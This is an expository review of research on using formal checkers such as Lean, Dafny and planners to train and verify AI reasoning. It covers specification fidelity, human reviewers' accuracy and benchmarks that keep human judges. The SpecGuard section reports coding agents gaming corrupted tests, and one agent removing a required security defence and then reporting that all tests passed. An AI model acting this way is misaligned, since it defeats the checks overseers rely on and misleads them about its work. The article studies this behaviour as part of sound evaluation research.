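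Zhang and colleagues therefore reported faithful plans separately. Across four kinds of planning task, the planner solved 70.8% of the problems as the model had written them, and 66.3% were both solved and faithful to the original text, so 6.4% of the solved problems were unfaithful. The best earlier method in their comparison, which used GPT-4o to write the PDDL, solved 35.5%, but that model was older and had not been trained for the task.

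### Whether the gains carry over to ordinary language

Most reasoning that people want from AI systems isn't in a formal language, so it matters whether training on formal checks helps elsewhere. Jha and colleagues say they don't claim to improve general reasoning.

Sun and Meel found that their training carried over to other logic puzzles. On Enigmata, a puzzle collection the model hadn't trained on, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 59.9%, compared with 47.9% for training that didn't encourage the model to use solvers or reward correct formulas. The training made little difference to mathematics. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model was right in 212 of 240 attempts, up from 208.

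The planning model also did well on tasks outside its training. For example, it solved 48% of a set of trip-planning problems, while GPT-4o, writing PDDL for a planner, solved 16%. However, the planning model is a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, and the comparison doesn't include Qwen2.5-7B before this training, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from the planner's feedback.

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer Lean's verdicts directly to ordinary-language proofs. They asked Claude models to prove about 17,800 theorems, writing each step in both English and Lean. The models couldn't see Lean's response, so they couldn't use it to repair their mistakes. If Lean rejected a step, the researchers labelled the matching English step and everything after it as incorrect. They then trained another model to judge proofs from the English text alone.

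Lean can reject a mathematically correct step, for instance because the model used the wrong command. A second model therefore read each error message, tried once to repair syntax errors, and classified the remaining failures. The researchers discarded the proofs whose failures seemed to come from the Lean code, which left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 steps, all labelled without annotators.

The labels are much more reliable for correct proofs than for incorrect ones. In an audit before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The filtering removed many of those mistakes, but in each of the two largest classes of error that the researchers kept, Opus 5 still considered 13 of 30 rejected steps sound. The researchers agree that most of these were correct steps with faulty Lean code.

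When Lean accepts a formal step, the step is valid, and so is the English version if it has the same meaning. But the mathematics may still be right when Lean rejects a step, so a developer who turns rejections into labels for English text relies on a model's judgement about why each step failed, as well as on Lean.

Even with these errors, the training helped Qwen3-4B judge olympiad proofs that people had graded. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of such proofs, its balanced accuracy rose from 53.8% to 66.4%. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs, so guessing would give 50%. Large commercial models that the researchers prompted but did not train reached 81% to 85%.

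The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B to solve problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its score on similar problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it became no better at judging proofs and did worse than before on all four benchmarks from outside the project.

### Comparing formal checks with human labels

The argument against human labels predicts that a model will learn more from a checker's verdicts than from people's verdicts on the same work. Testing this would require the same task, model and training budget for both. Most of these studies made other comparisons:

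| Study | Source of feedback | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Compiler, tests, algebra and chemistry software | Supervised training and a yes-or-no reward |
| Yang and colleagues | Model checker | The same model before training |
| *Re:Form* | Dafny | Supervised training and commercial models |
| Kim and Yun | Lean | The same model before training and a yes-or-no reward |
| Sun and Meel | Solvers | Tool training without a reward for correct formulas |
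| Zhang and colleagues | Planner | GPT-4o with three prompting methods |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Lean, with a model's review | Human labels on different solutions |

The first six rows are evidence that formal feedback can improve a model, and some show that detailed feedback can work better than a yes-or-no reward. None of the six includes a model trained on human preferences or human step labels for the same task. Kim and Yun say they left out learned process reward models because the large annotated datasets those models need don't yet exist for Lean.

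Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues came closest. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on their Lean labels and another on PRM800K, the human step labels that OpenAI collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Both copies had the same training method and 500 updates. The benchmarks use different measures, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

| Benchmark | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels |
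|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

The model trained on Lean labels did better than the model trained on human labels on four of the five benchmarks. The first result is the weakest evidence, because that benchmark came from the same process and the same Claude models as the Lean training data. The result on IMO-GradingBench is more impressive, because the model trained on Lean labels agreed with human graders more often than the one trained on human labels.

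The two sets of training data differ in content as well as in how they were labelled. PRM800K contains short solutions to problems with a final answer, while the Lean set contains proofs. Training on the human labels worked best on ProcessBench, where the solutions are also short and come from similar problems, and training on the Lean labels worked better on the two benchmarks of hard proofs. This pattern would be likely even if both sets of labels were equally accurate, because a model usually does best on material like its training data. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet separate the effect of the labels from the effect of training on proofs.

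The advantage was also smaller in practice than it appears in the table. When each model had to choose one of 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, the model trained on Lean labels chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, and the model trained on human labels did so 33.2% of the time. Choosing at random would have succeeded 32.4% of the time.

Wen and colleagues found that models trained on true correctness misled evaluators far less, which is more direct evidence about imperfect rewards. But the researchers judged correctness by answer keys and test suites, so the result supports training on verified answers in general more than training with formal checkers in particular.

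A direct test would have annotators and Lean separately label every step of the same proofs. Researchers would then train a copy of the same model on each set of labels and test both copies on new proofs whose correctness they had established in some other way. If the two copies did equally well, developers would still have a reason to prefer Lean, since PRM800K required about 800,000 human labels.

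## Whether a specification says what was meant

When Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement someone wrote, which may not be what they meant. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone might write it in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". But Lean's natural numbers include 0. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the Lean statement is false even though the theorem is true.

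Fidelity is the match between a formal specification and what its author meant. The argument against human labels depends on fidelity because its sixth premise is that the formal requirement expresses what people wanted. Lean can't warn the author about the Fermat statement, because the statement is valid Lean.

The author would probably discover this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. Errors that make a specification too demanding usually lead to a failed proof, but errors that make it too weak are harder to notice, because they leave less to prove and the checker accepts the result. Suppose the author remembers to exclude 0 but types n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3. The statement is then true and Lean will accept a proof of it, but the proof covers only a case that mathematicians settled centuries ago.

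### Why no program can certify fidelity

Lahiri (2024) argues in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches the user's intent, because the intent is informal and the specification is formal. A checker compares one formal object with another, so somebody would first have to write the intent in a formal language. That text would be a second specification, and it would be just as uncertain whether it matched the intent.

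The problem affects even tiny programs. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A developer can write an exact specification for either reading and prove a program correct against it, but only the person who made the request knows which reading they meant. When a benchmark task called for the second reading, GPT-4 wrote a specification for the first.

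*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. This is because whether an expression has a definite meaning can depend on the answer to an arbitrarily hard computational question. The result concerns the worst case, and doesn't show that the papers mathematicians normally write are so hard to translate.

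A requirement can also be exact and still miss what people cared about. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a flow to "blow up", or become infinitely fast at some point. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published an internal AI system's proof that the equations allow blow-up. The proof applies a carefully designed external force to the fluid, which one option in the official problem statement allows.

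Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no external force. Less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians showed that its method can't work without one. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem about the equations unsolved. Diego Córdoba, who had helped to develop the approach with a force, thinks including one makes complete sense because every known fluid is subject to some external force.

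The theorem is proved and answers the official question, but there is disagreement about whether that was the right question. The statement had been public since 2000, but few experts had considered that the equations might blow up only when a force acts on the fluid. A formal version of the official statement could be faithful to the text and still not settle that disagreement.

### How well people judge formal statements

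No program can certify that a specification says what was meant, so people have to judge this, and they make mistakes at it too. In *FormalAlign*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave Lean experts 80 mathematics problems, each with a Lean statement, and asked whether the two matched. The set was balanced between matches and mismatches. They made the mismatches by altering correct statements, for example by changing a number or an exponent, or by pairing a problem with another problem's statement. In one example, the base of a cone has an area of 30 in the problem but 31 in the Lean statement.

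The paper describes four experts but gives results for three, who were right 83.75%, 77.5% and 77.5% of the time. They averaged 79.58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each expert needed about three hours, or a little over two minutes per problem. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges), was only 0.49.

That kappa means that two experts agreed on at least 74% of the problems on average. If they had made their mistakes independently, we would expect about 67%. Some problems therefore probably misled more than one expert, unless the answer key was wrong about them. The key could well have been wrong in places, because the researchers also created mismatches by adding a variable that the rest of the statement never uses. An unused variable doesn't change the meaning of a theorem, so an expert who correctly accepted such a statement would have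 been marked wrong.

The experts may therefore have done better than 79.58%. But they only had to compare short statements of competition problems with a few lines of English. Checking a statement from research mathematics is usually harder.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, studied a task closer to approving a specification before using it. Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "the speed stays below 2 metres per second for the next ten seconds". The researchers showed 62 people the starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue, whether some plan could meet it and still lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

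Each person received instructions and practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 short specifications of 17 to 49 symbols, earning more money for correct answers. On average, they were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three answers.

Unfamiliar notation doesn't explain the poor results. The researchers presented some specifications as formulas, some in English and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English versions but were not detectably more accurate with them.

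Participants were also biased towards judging that a specification guaranteed a win. They were right more often than not when it did, but usually wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, without considering whether another permitted plan would lose. Because reviewers share this bias, a majority vote among more of them would make it worse. The bias also leads reviewers to accept specifications that are too weak, which are the most dangerous kind.

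Most participants came from the general public, and thirteen said they were familiar with formal methods. Participants who were more familiar tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and these thirteen were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment doesn't show how well specialists check specifications in their own field, because few participants practise this kind of checking and none had worked with this game before.

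Siu and colleagues summarise earlier studies of trained people, which found better but uneven results. Students on a specification course correctly interpreted symbols in the specification language Z 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described specifications in temporal logic as understandable to people, and found that none had tested this on anyone but the papers' own authors.

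### Lean code that comes with a written paper

When a paper in ordinary language comes with Lean code, the reader often has to work out what the code establishes. None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew from its October 2026 release had Lean code, which might suggest that any paper with Lean code is safe.

Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete.

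Lean's tools can't detect this kind of gap. Comparator can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in a trusted file, but someone has to compare that statement with the paper. Readers also have to make sure that Lean has processed the relevant code. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, include a check that Lean compiles the file containing the main theorem. As of November, nobody had systematically done such checks on OpenAI's release, although Xena had no reason to expect failures.

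Even if the Lean statement matches the paper's theorem, the Lean proof may follow a different route from the written one. The Navier–Stokes result is an example. Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalising and checking it in Lean.

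Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the written proof with the Lean version. One lemma in the written proof concerns an operation that turns one function into another. It bounds the first m derivatives of the result using m + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the closest Lean result uses m + 5. Both arguments rely on an infinite sum over frequencies. In the written proof, the terms shrink with the cube of the frequency, the smallest whole power for which the two-dimensional sum is finite. In the Lean proof, they shrink with the fourth power, which requires the extra derivative. The Lean code therefore doesn't establish the paper's stronger bound, although Lean accepted the main theorem without it.

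Elsewhere, the written proof and the Lean proof use different methods to bound the effect of pressure and arrive at different bounds. Such changes can happen because the AI system succeeds when Lean accepts its proof, so it can replace a written argument with any other that works. When Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT the false proof about the cubic polynomial described earlier and asked it to write that argument in Lean, it instead returned a correct proof with the right factoring.

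Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the Lean check doesn't cover the written lemmas, so mathematicians should review those as carefully as those in any other paper. This matters to readers who want to use the four-derivative bound in later work or learn from the written argument.

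Whether the formal version matches the English also matters for training. With the Lean labels of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, for example, a faulty English step gets the label "correct" if the Lean step beside it is valid. A developer who wants labels for written proofs therefore needs every formal step to match its English counterpart. Only the theorem's statement has to match if the aim is just to find out whether the theorem is true.

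### Short statements and long definitions

The strongest argument for formal checking is that a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state in Lean, while Anthropic's proof of it takes 13 million lines. When Kevin Buzzard's project tried to compile that proof, an ordinary machine ran out of memory.

Buzzard, the mathematician who runs Xena, eventually compiled the 13 million lines on a borrowed computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nobody has to read them to trust the result, and any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the problem with 0 in the faulty version of the statement.

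A short statement can depend on long definitions. The terms in Fermat's Last Theorem are simple, and Lean's main mathematical library, which experts have checked carefully, already defines them. But the library doesn't yet define everything research mathematicians use. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

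The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof that its AI system had produced. The statement is a few lines long, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups that belong to none of the infinite families on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

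Small risks of error add up when a statement depends on many definitions. If it depends on 100, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a mistake that reviewers missed, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Xena considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because many possible mistakes would make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on the list. If a faulty definition replaced one of the sporadic groups with some other group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The proof is much weaker evidence against a definition that is too loose, because an entry that covered many groups instead of one would make the theorem easier to prove.

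Reviewers can look for loose definitions by proving known facts about them. For example, the smallest sporadic group has exactly 7,920 elements. If Lean accepts a proof that every group matching the definition of this group has that size, the definition excludes groups of other sizes. Proving several such facts would make a serious mistake unlikely. Once people have checked a definition, they can reuse it in later statements. For now, though, the statements that need the most new definitions are often at the edge of research, where AI systems are producing many of their results.

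### Testing specifications against wrong outputs

Developers can test whether a program's specification is too weak by checking whether it allows outputs known to be wrong. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train models that write specifications for existing Dafny programs. In one example, a program returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. A model might write a specification that covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the array. Dafny can prove that the program meets this specification, but the specification would also allow an output of 100 for the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

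A stronger specification also requires the result to be one of the numbers in the array. The researchers compare the two on four wrong outputs:

| Array | Correct output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

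The weak specification rejects one wrong output in four and scores 0.25. The stronger one scores 0.75 and would need a condition for empty arrays to score 1. In training, a specification first has to pass Dafny's check, and then its reward rises with the number of wrong outputs it rejects. After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters was tested on a benchmark unlike its training data. It passed Dafny's check about 50% more often than after supervised training alone, and its score for rejecting wrong outputs was about 26% higher. Both figures are relative increases.

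Huang and colleagues run the program and treat its outputs as correct, so their score has the same limit as the reward in *Re:Form*. If the program returns −1 for an empty array, a complete specification has to include that, even if the person who asked for the program wanted an error message.

Lahiri avoids relying on the program by starting from tests, each consisting of an input and the output that people want for it. A specification is correct for a set of tests if it accepts all of them. Its completeness is the share of altered outputs that it rejects:

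completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried

One task was to find the numbers that two lists have in common. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the answer is 4 and 5. GPT-4's specification required every number in the output to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An output of 4 alone meets these conditions, and so does an empty output, which is the same loophole as in the sorting example. The specification scored only 0.6, although the people who built the dataset had labelled it "strong".

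Lahiri's tool could process 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications, and its scores matched the human labels in most cases. It found at least two more specifications that were labelled "strong" but were weaker than that. In one, the program was supposed to return the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but the specification allowed any value at least that large. The reviewers had missed these faults when they read the specifications, but checking a few altered outputs exposed them.

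The tool also rejected some correct specifications because people had copied the tests incorrectly. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. Tests like these still depend on human judgement, but most people would find it easier to check the cube of 5 than a formula with several logical conditions. The method's main weakness is that it tries only some altered outputs, so a specification that scores 1 may still accept a wrong output that nobody tried.

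### Translating specifications back into ordinary language

Another way to check a specification is to translate it back into ordinary language and ask its author whether that is what they meant. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) does this for signal temporal logic. A language model turns the user's request into a formula, and the system then shows the user an English description of the formula but not the formula itself. The user accepts the description or explains what is wrong with it, in which case the model tries again, for up to ten rounds.

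In one example, the user wanted a blind to remain closed for the next five minutes. According to its description, the first formula required the blind to be closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user replied that it had to stay closed throughout. The model then changed one symbol, from "at some point" to "always", and the user accepted the new description. Someone who doesn't know the notation would have had no reason to question the original symbol.

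Ye and Yin expect translating a formula back into English to be easier than translating a request into a formula, because a formula has an exact meaning and a request may not. In their tests, judgements based on these English descriptions agreed with experts on 398 of 400 cases (99.5%). When language models compared the request directly with the formula, they agreed with experts on 92.8% or 94.4% of cases. The comparison isn't quite even, since three models worked together on the descriptions and only one on each direct comparison.

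The main experiment used 500 requirements that experts had written for systems such as drones and smart homes. The best models produced an acceptable formula about 89% of the time on the first attempt, and 98.0% to 99.2% of the time with feedback. Telling a model only that it was wrong helped much less than explaining the mistake. In this experiment, though, a language model played the user. Experts later reviewed 634 formulas that the system had accepted and confirmed 629.

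Feedback helps little when a model is too weak to use it. The smallest model improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%. A somewhat larger model was given four requirements for a robot and omitted three of them in all ten rounds, even though the descriptions made the omissions clear. That failure was at least visible, because the system reported that it had no accepted formula.

Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real users, who tried the same 40 requirements with each of seven models. The users accepted a formula in 72.1% of all sessions, and in at least 92.5% of the sessions with each of the four strongest models. Acceptance doesn't prove that a formula was right, because the users saw only an English description translated from the formula, and a mistake in that translation could hide a mistake in the formula. People's tendency to approve specifications could also have raised the rate.

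These results seem to conflict with those of Siu and colleagues, whose participants did no better when they read specifications in English, but the tasks were different. Ye and Yin's users had to recognise whether a description matched a requirement they already had in mind. Participants in Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag study had to work out whether a specification would guarantee the result they wanted, which meant thinking through every plan it allowed. Back-translation therefore seems well suited to catching translation errors, but less helpful when a requirement has a consequence that its author hasn't thought of.

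Bastounis and colleagues object to using back-translation for mathematical papers, because someone would have to check that the new English version is faithful to the Lean proof, and then that its reasoning matches the original. The objection is weaker for a short formula about a blind than for a long proof. A description of a theorem's statement may also leave out what matters most. If the Fermat statement that includes 0 were translated back into English as "for all natural numbers", many mathematicians would approve it, since they often use that phrase for the numbers from 1 up.

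An example can expose such a difference more clearly than a description. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs for a request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and has the user judge whether a particular output is right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, the user might see the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the output 2, 2. A user who rejects that output rules out every program that keeps repeated numbers, without reading any code or formulas.

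In a small controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and most preferred working with it. The programming problems came from benchmarks and were much simpler than most real software. TiCoder also depends on differences among the candidate programs. If they are all based on the same misreading of the request, there is no disagreement to show the user, who may never learn that there was another reading.

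## Dividing the work between human judges and checkers

A checker can take over a judgement only after someone has stated the requirement exactly, and ordinary requests often leave much of it out. Software developers usually describe a fault in an issue report, a few paragraphs of plain English, and they write separate tests for the repair. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) used language models to turn such reports into Lean specifications. The results suggest which requirements a machine can check and which still need a person.

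### Which behaviour a specification can capture

Before a coding agent starts work, SpecGuard looks for tests that contradict the issue report. An agent can pass such a test only by doing the wrong thing, and agents rarely report the conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated on 81% of tasks whose tests had been deliberately corrupted. In one case, an agent removed a security defence that the task required it to keep, then reported that all the tests passed.

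The system uses a language model in three roles. In the first, the model reads the issue report and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean specification of the intended behaviour. In the second, it translates the tests into Lean. In the third, it writes a connector, which runs the specification on each test's input and compares the result with the output the test requires. If they differ, Lean can certify that the specification and the test conflict.

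One issue report concerned how Django, a web framework, writes years, which should have four digits. The researchers had changed a test to expect "001" for the year 1. The specification pads years to four digits with zeros, giving "0001", and a proof in Lean showed that no program that agrees with the specification could pass the test.

Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench and ran SpecGuard on them three times with GPT-5.6 Sol. SpecGuard certified a conflict in 51.1% of runs and found one but did not fully prove it in another 5.9%. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1% and returned "inconclusive" in 34.9%.

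The certification rate was 55.0% when the issue report specified the disputed behaviour, 51.1% when the behaviour was closely related to the report, and 32.0% when the report didn't specify it. The rate also depended on what a specification would have to describe:

| What the disputed behaviour depends on | Tasks | Conflict certified | Inconclusive | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence of changes to stored values | 18 | 68.5% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
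| Only the inputs given | 81 | 63.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| The surrounding software framework | 202 | 51.0% | 35.3% | 8.6% |
| Something outside the program | 5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Particular data stored in the project | 28 | 25.0% | 41.7% | 27.4% |
| A long computation | 15 | 17.8% | 68.9% | 2.2% |

Certification rates were low for both long computations and stored data, but the results for stored data are more worrying. The system usually failed to finish long computations and reported the failure, but it gave a wrong verdict on stored data more than a quarter of the time, so a developer would have had no warning.

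When the report doesn't specify the disputed behaviour, "inconclusive" is the right result. One report was about joining matrices with no rows or columns, but the corrupted test checked the product of two matrices. The specification described only the shapes of joined matrices, so the connector had nothing to compare with the test.

The 32.0% of certificates for unspecified behaviour therefore need careful interpretation. The researchers had corrupted every test, so each of these certificates counted as a success. But if the report didn't settle what the program should do, the model probably supplied the requirement itself, from the code or from general knowledge. A developer who relied on such a certificate would be letting the model set the software's requirements.

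The researchers examined 99 wrong verdicts from runs with four models to find out why SpecGuard missed conflicts. They traced 69% to the connector, 20% to incorrect or overly narrow specifications and 8% to the translation of the tests. None came from Lean's proof checking. The connector can cause an error even when the specification and the translated test are both correct, because it can compare them in different situations. When the researchers also supplied the original test, which showed what was in dispute, the certification rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 67.0%.

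A verdict can also be right even though its proof is worthless. In one task, the corrupted test expected an error message where the program should have saved a file. The specification had no way to represent an error, so the connector returned "fails" without using the test. Lean accepted the proof, and would have accepted it whatever the test required. An experienced Lean user audited 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. The 52 included all 30 from two Claude models and 22 of the 30 from GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

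SpecGuard did much better at writing specifications for small, self-contained problems. On 187 programming exercises, Lean proved 96.3% of its specifications equivalent to human-written ones. On 22 real conflicts from public software projects, it certified 8 and was inconclusive on 12.

Inconclusive results are useful if someone reviews them. If people review every task that SpecGuard flags or can't settle, they will see about 92% of the corrupted tasks, but they will also have to look at roughly 24% of the sound ones. A language model that judged the same corrupted tasks directly, by majority vote, never returned "inconclusive" and passed 39.8% of them as sound.

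### Checking the question instead of the answer

SpecGuard treats the issue report as correct, so somebody has to be responsible for the requirements in it. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes this as a general division of labour: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." He is responding to a colleague's worry that models write faster than anyone can read, which leads people to skim and trust the output. A reviewer with a machine-checked proof can skip its hundreds of pages and focus on whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

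Miranda writes that reviewers must still understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and that shallow reading remains a problem. He considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof. He expects checking a translation to take far less work than checking a proof, but gives no measurements.

That expectation is reasonable for Fermat's Last Theorem, but much less so for a statement that depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. Reviewers also make mistakes on short statements. The Lean experts in the FormalAlign study were right only about 80% of the time. So the proposal gives people less material to judge, but each line takes more time and skill.

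People have to decide what they want before anyone can formalise it. This would be true even if, as Miranda suggests, most of what people care about, including love, could be expressed mathematically. In 51 of SpecGuard's 349 tasks, for example, the issue report didn't specify the disputed behaviour, and a more expressive formal language wouldn't have supplied the missing requirement.

### Evaluations that kept human judges

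First Proof tests AI systems on unpublished research mathematics, and its organisers chose to have people read every solution. The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and some solutions proved nearly impossible to vet. The organisers recruited 30 mathematicians for the second round, which *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers considered human referees essential because AI systems can take unconventional routes to a solution and can invent facts.

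Four systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 solutions, since one system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it, although they did know that it came from an AI. They gave most weight to correctness and chose one of four grades, which the editors combined into a single decision:

| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
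|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor citations or writing | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the approach | 19 |

The organisers told referees to class a revision as minor rather than major if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could repair the error and they saw no need to check the repair. They also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations, so a correct proof could not fail because of its style.

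Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two grades. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system solved six. These results are for models public in May 2026, and some laboratories already had stronger ones.

Lean would catch some of the errors the referees found. One solution cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. Another used a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere, a mistake the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate. In Lean, an author would have to prove such a result or declare it as an axiom, but someone would first have to formalise the background theory.

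Other faults did not affect validity. Three systems solved a problem about folded strips by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz. Some reused its terminology and even its labels without crediting him for the argument. The mathematics was correct, so a proof checker would have accepted a formal version of it. The referees noticed because they knew the paper, and one had apparently written it. He wrote in his review that it was "pretty shocking" that a solution cited other papers on the subject but not his.

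The referees also had to judge what counted as an answer. One problem asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, which means describing them as counts of some natural kind of object. Three systems gave correct but different formulas. Lean could in principle confirm each formula, but no formal definition determines whether the objects are natural enough to explain anything. The referees thought one interpretation was the nicest but a bit contrived.

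Another problem was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. Nobody knows the full answer, and the authors' own solution covers only values up to 10⁻⁴⁶ in the range still in doubt. One system proved the inequality for two families of values, one of them apparently new, and gave counterexamples for other values. The referees recommended minor revisions. Someone had to decide how much progress was enough, because a formal specification that required an answer for every value of p would have rejected both this solution and the authors' own, and one that accepted any partial answer would have let trivial ones through.

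Referees did not always agree. On one solution, one referee saw no real faults and another wanted minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. On another, they debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. They agreed that it had a major gap because it wrongly claimed that a fact was in the literature. They thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. So they disagreed about how hard the gap would be to fill, which a checker doesn't measure.

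The referees worked for two days. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The solutions tended to cover routine steps in great detail and difficult ones only briefly, so their length did little to help a reader find the weak point. This supports Miranda's case for having a machine check the steps, and it also shows how much work would be left for people.

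In software, too, a change can pass a check without being wanted. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the result doesn't establish a basic limit on their ability.

The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainer would merge a change, meaning adopt it into the project. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that developers now take correct code for granted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an early version of the benchmark combined tests that the agent couldn't see with a rubric that a maintainer wrote. The rubric covered whether the change behaved correctly and left other features working, as well as its style and whether it followed the project's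 conventions.

FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, still measures whether a maintainer would merge the change. A program can easily check some conventions in a rubric, such as how to indent code. Others, such as whether a new function belongs in the project, depend on what the maintainers plan to do next. The maintainer makes these decisions once, before seeing any output, as with a marking scheme.

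### Formal checks on single steps

People and models write most proofs in ordinary language, and formalising a whole proof can be slow, so some researchers formalise only the steps that seem doubtful. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this to find the first error in a written proof.

Their system first splits the proof into small moves, such as deriving a fact or dividing the argument into cases. A language model picks out suspicious moves and writes out the claim each one would have to establish. The system translates each claim into Lean, and a language model scores how faithful the translation is. The system tries to prove the claim or its negation only if the score is high enough. If it can prove neither, it treats the result as inconclusive, not as evidence of an error.

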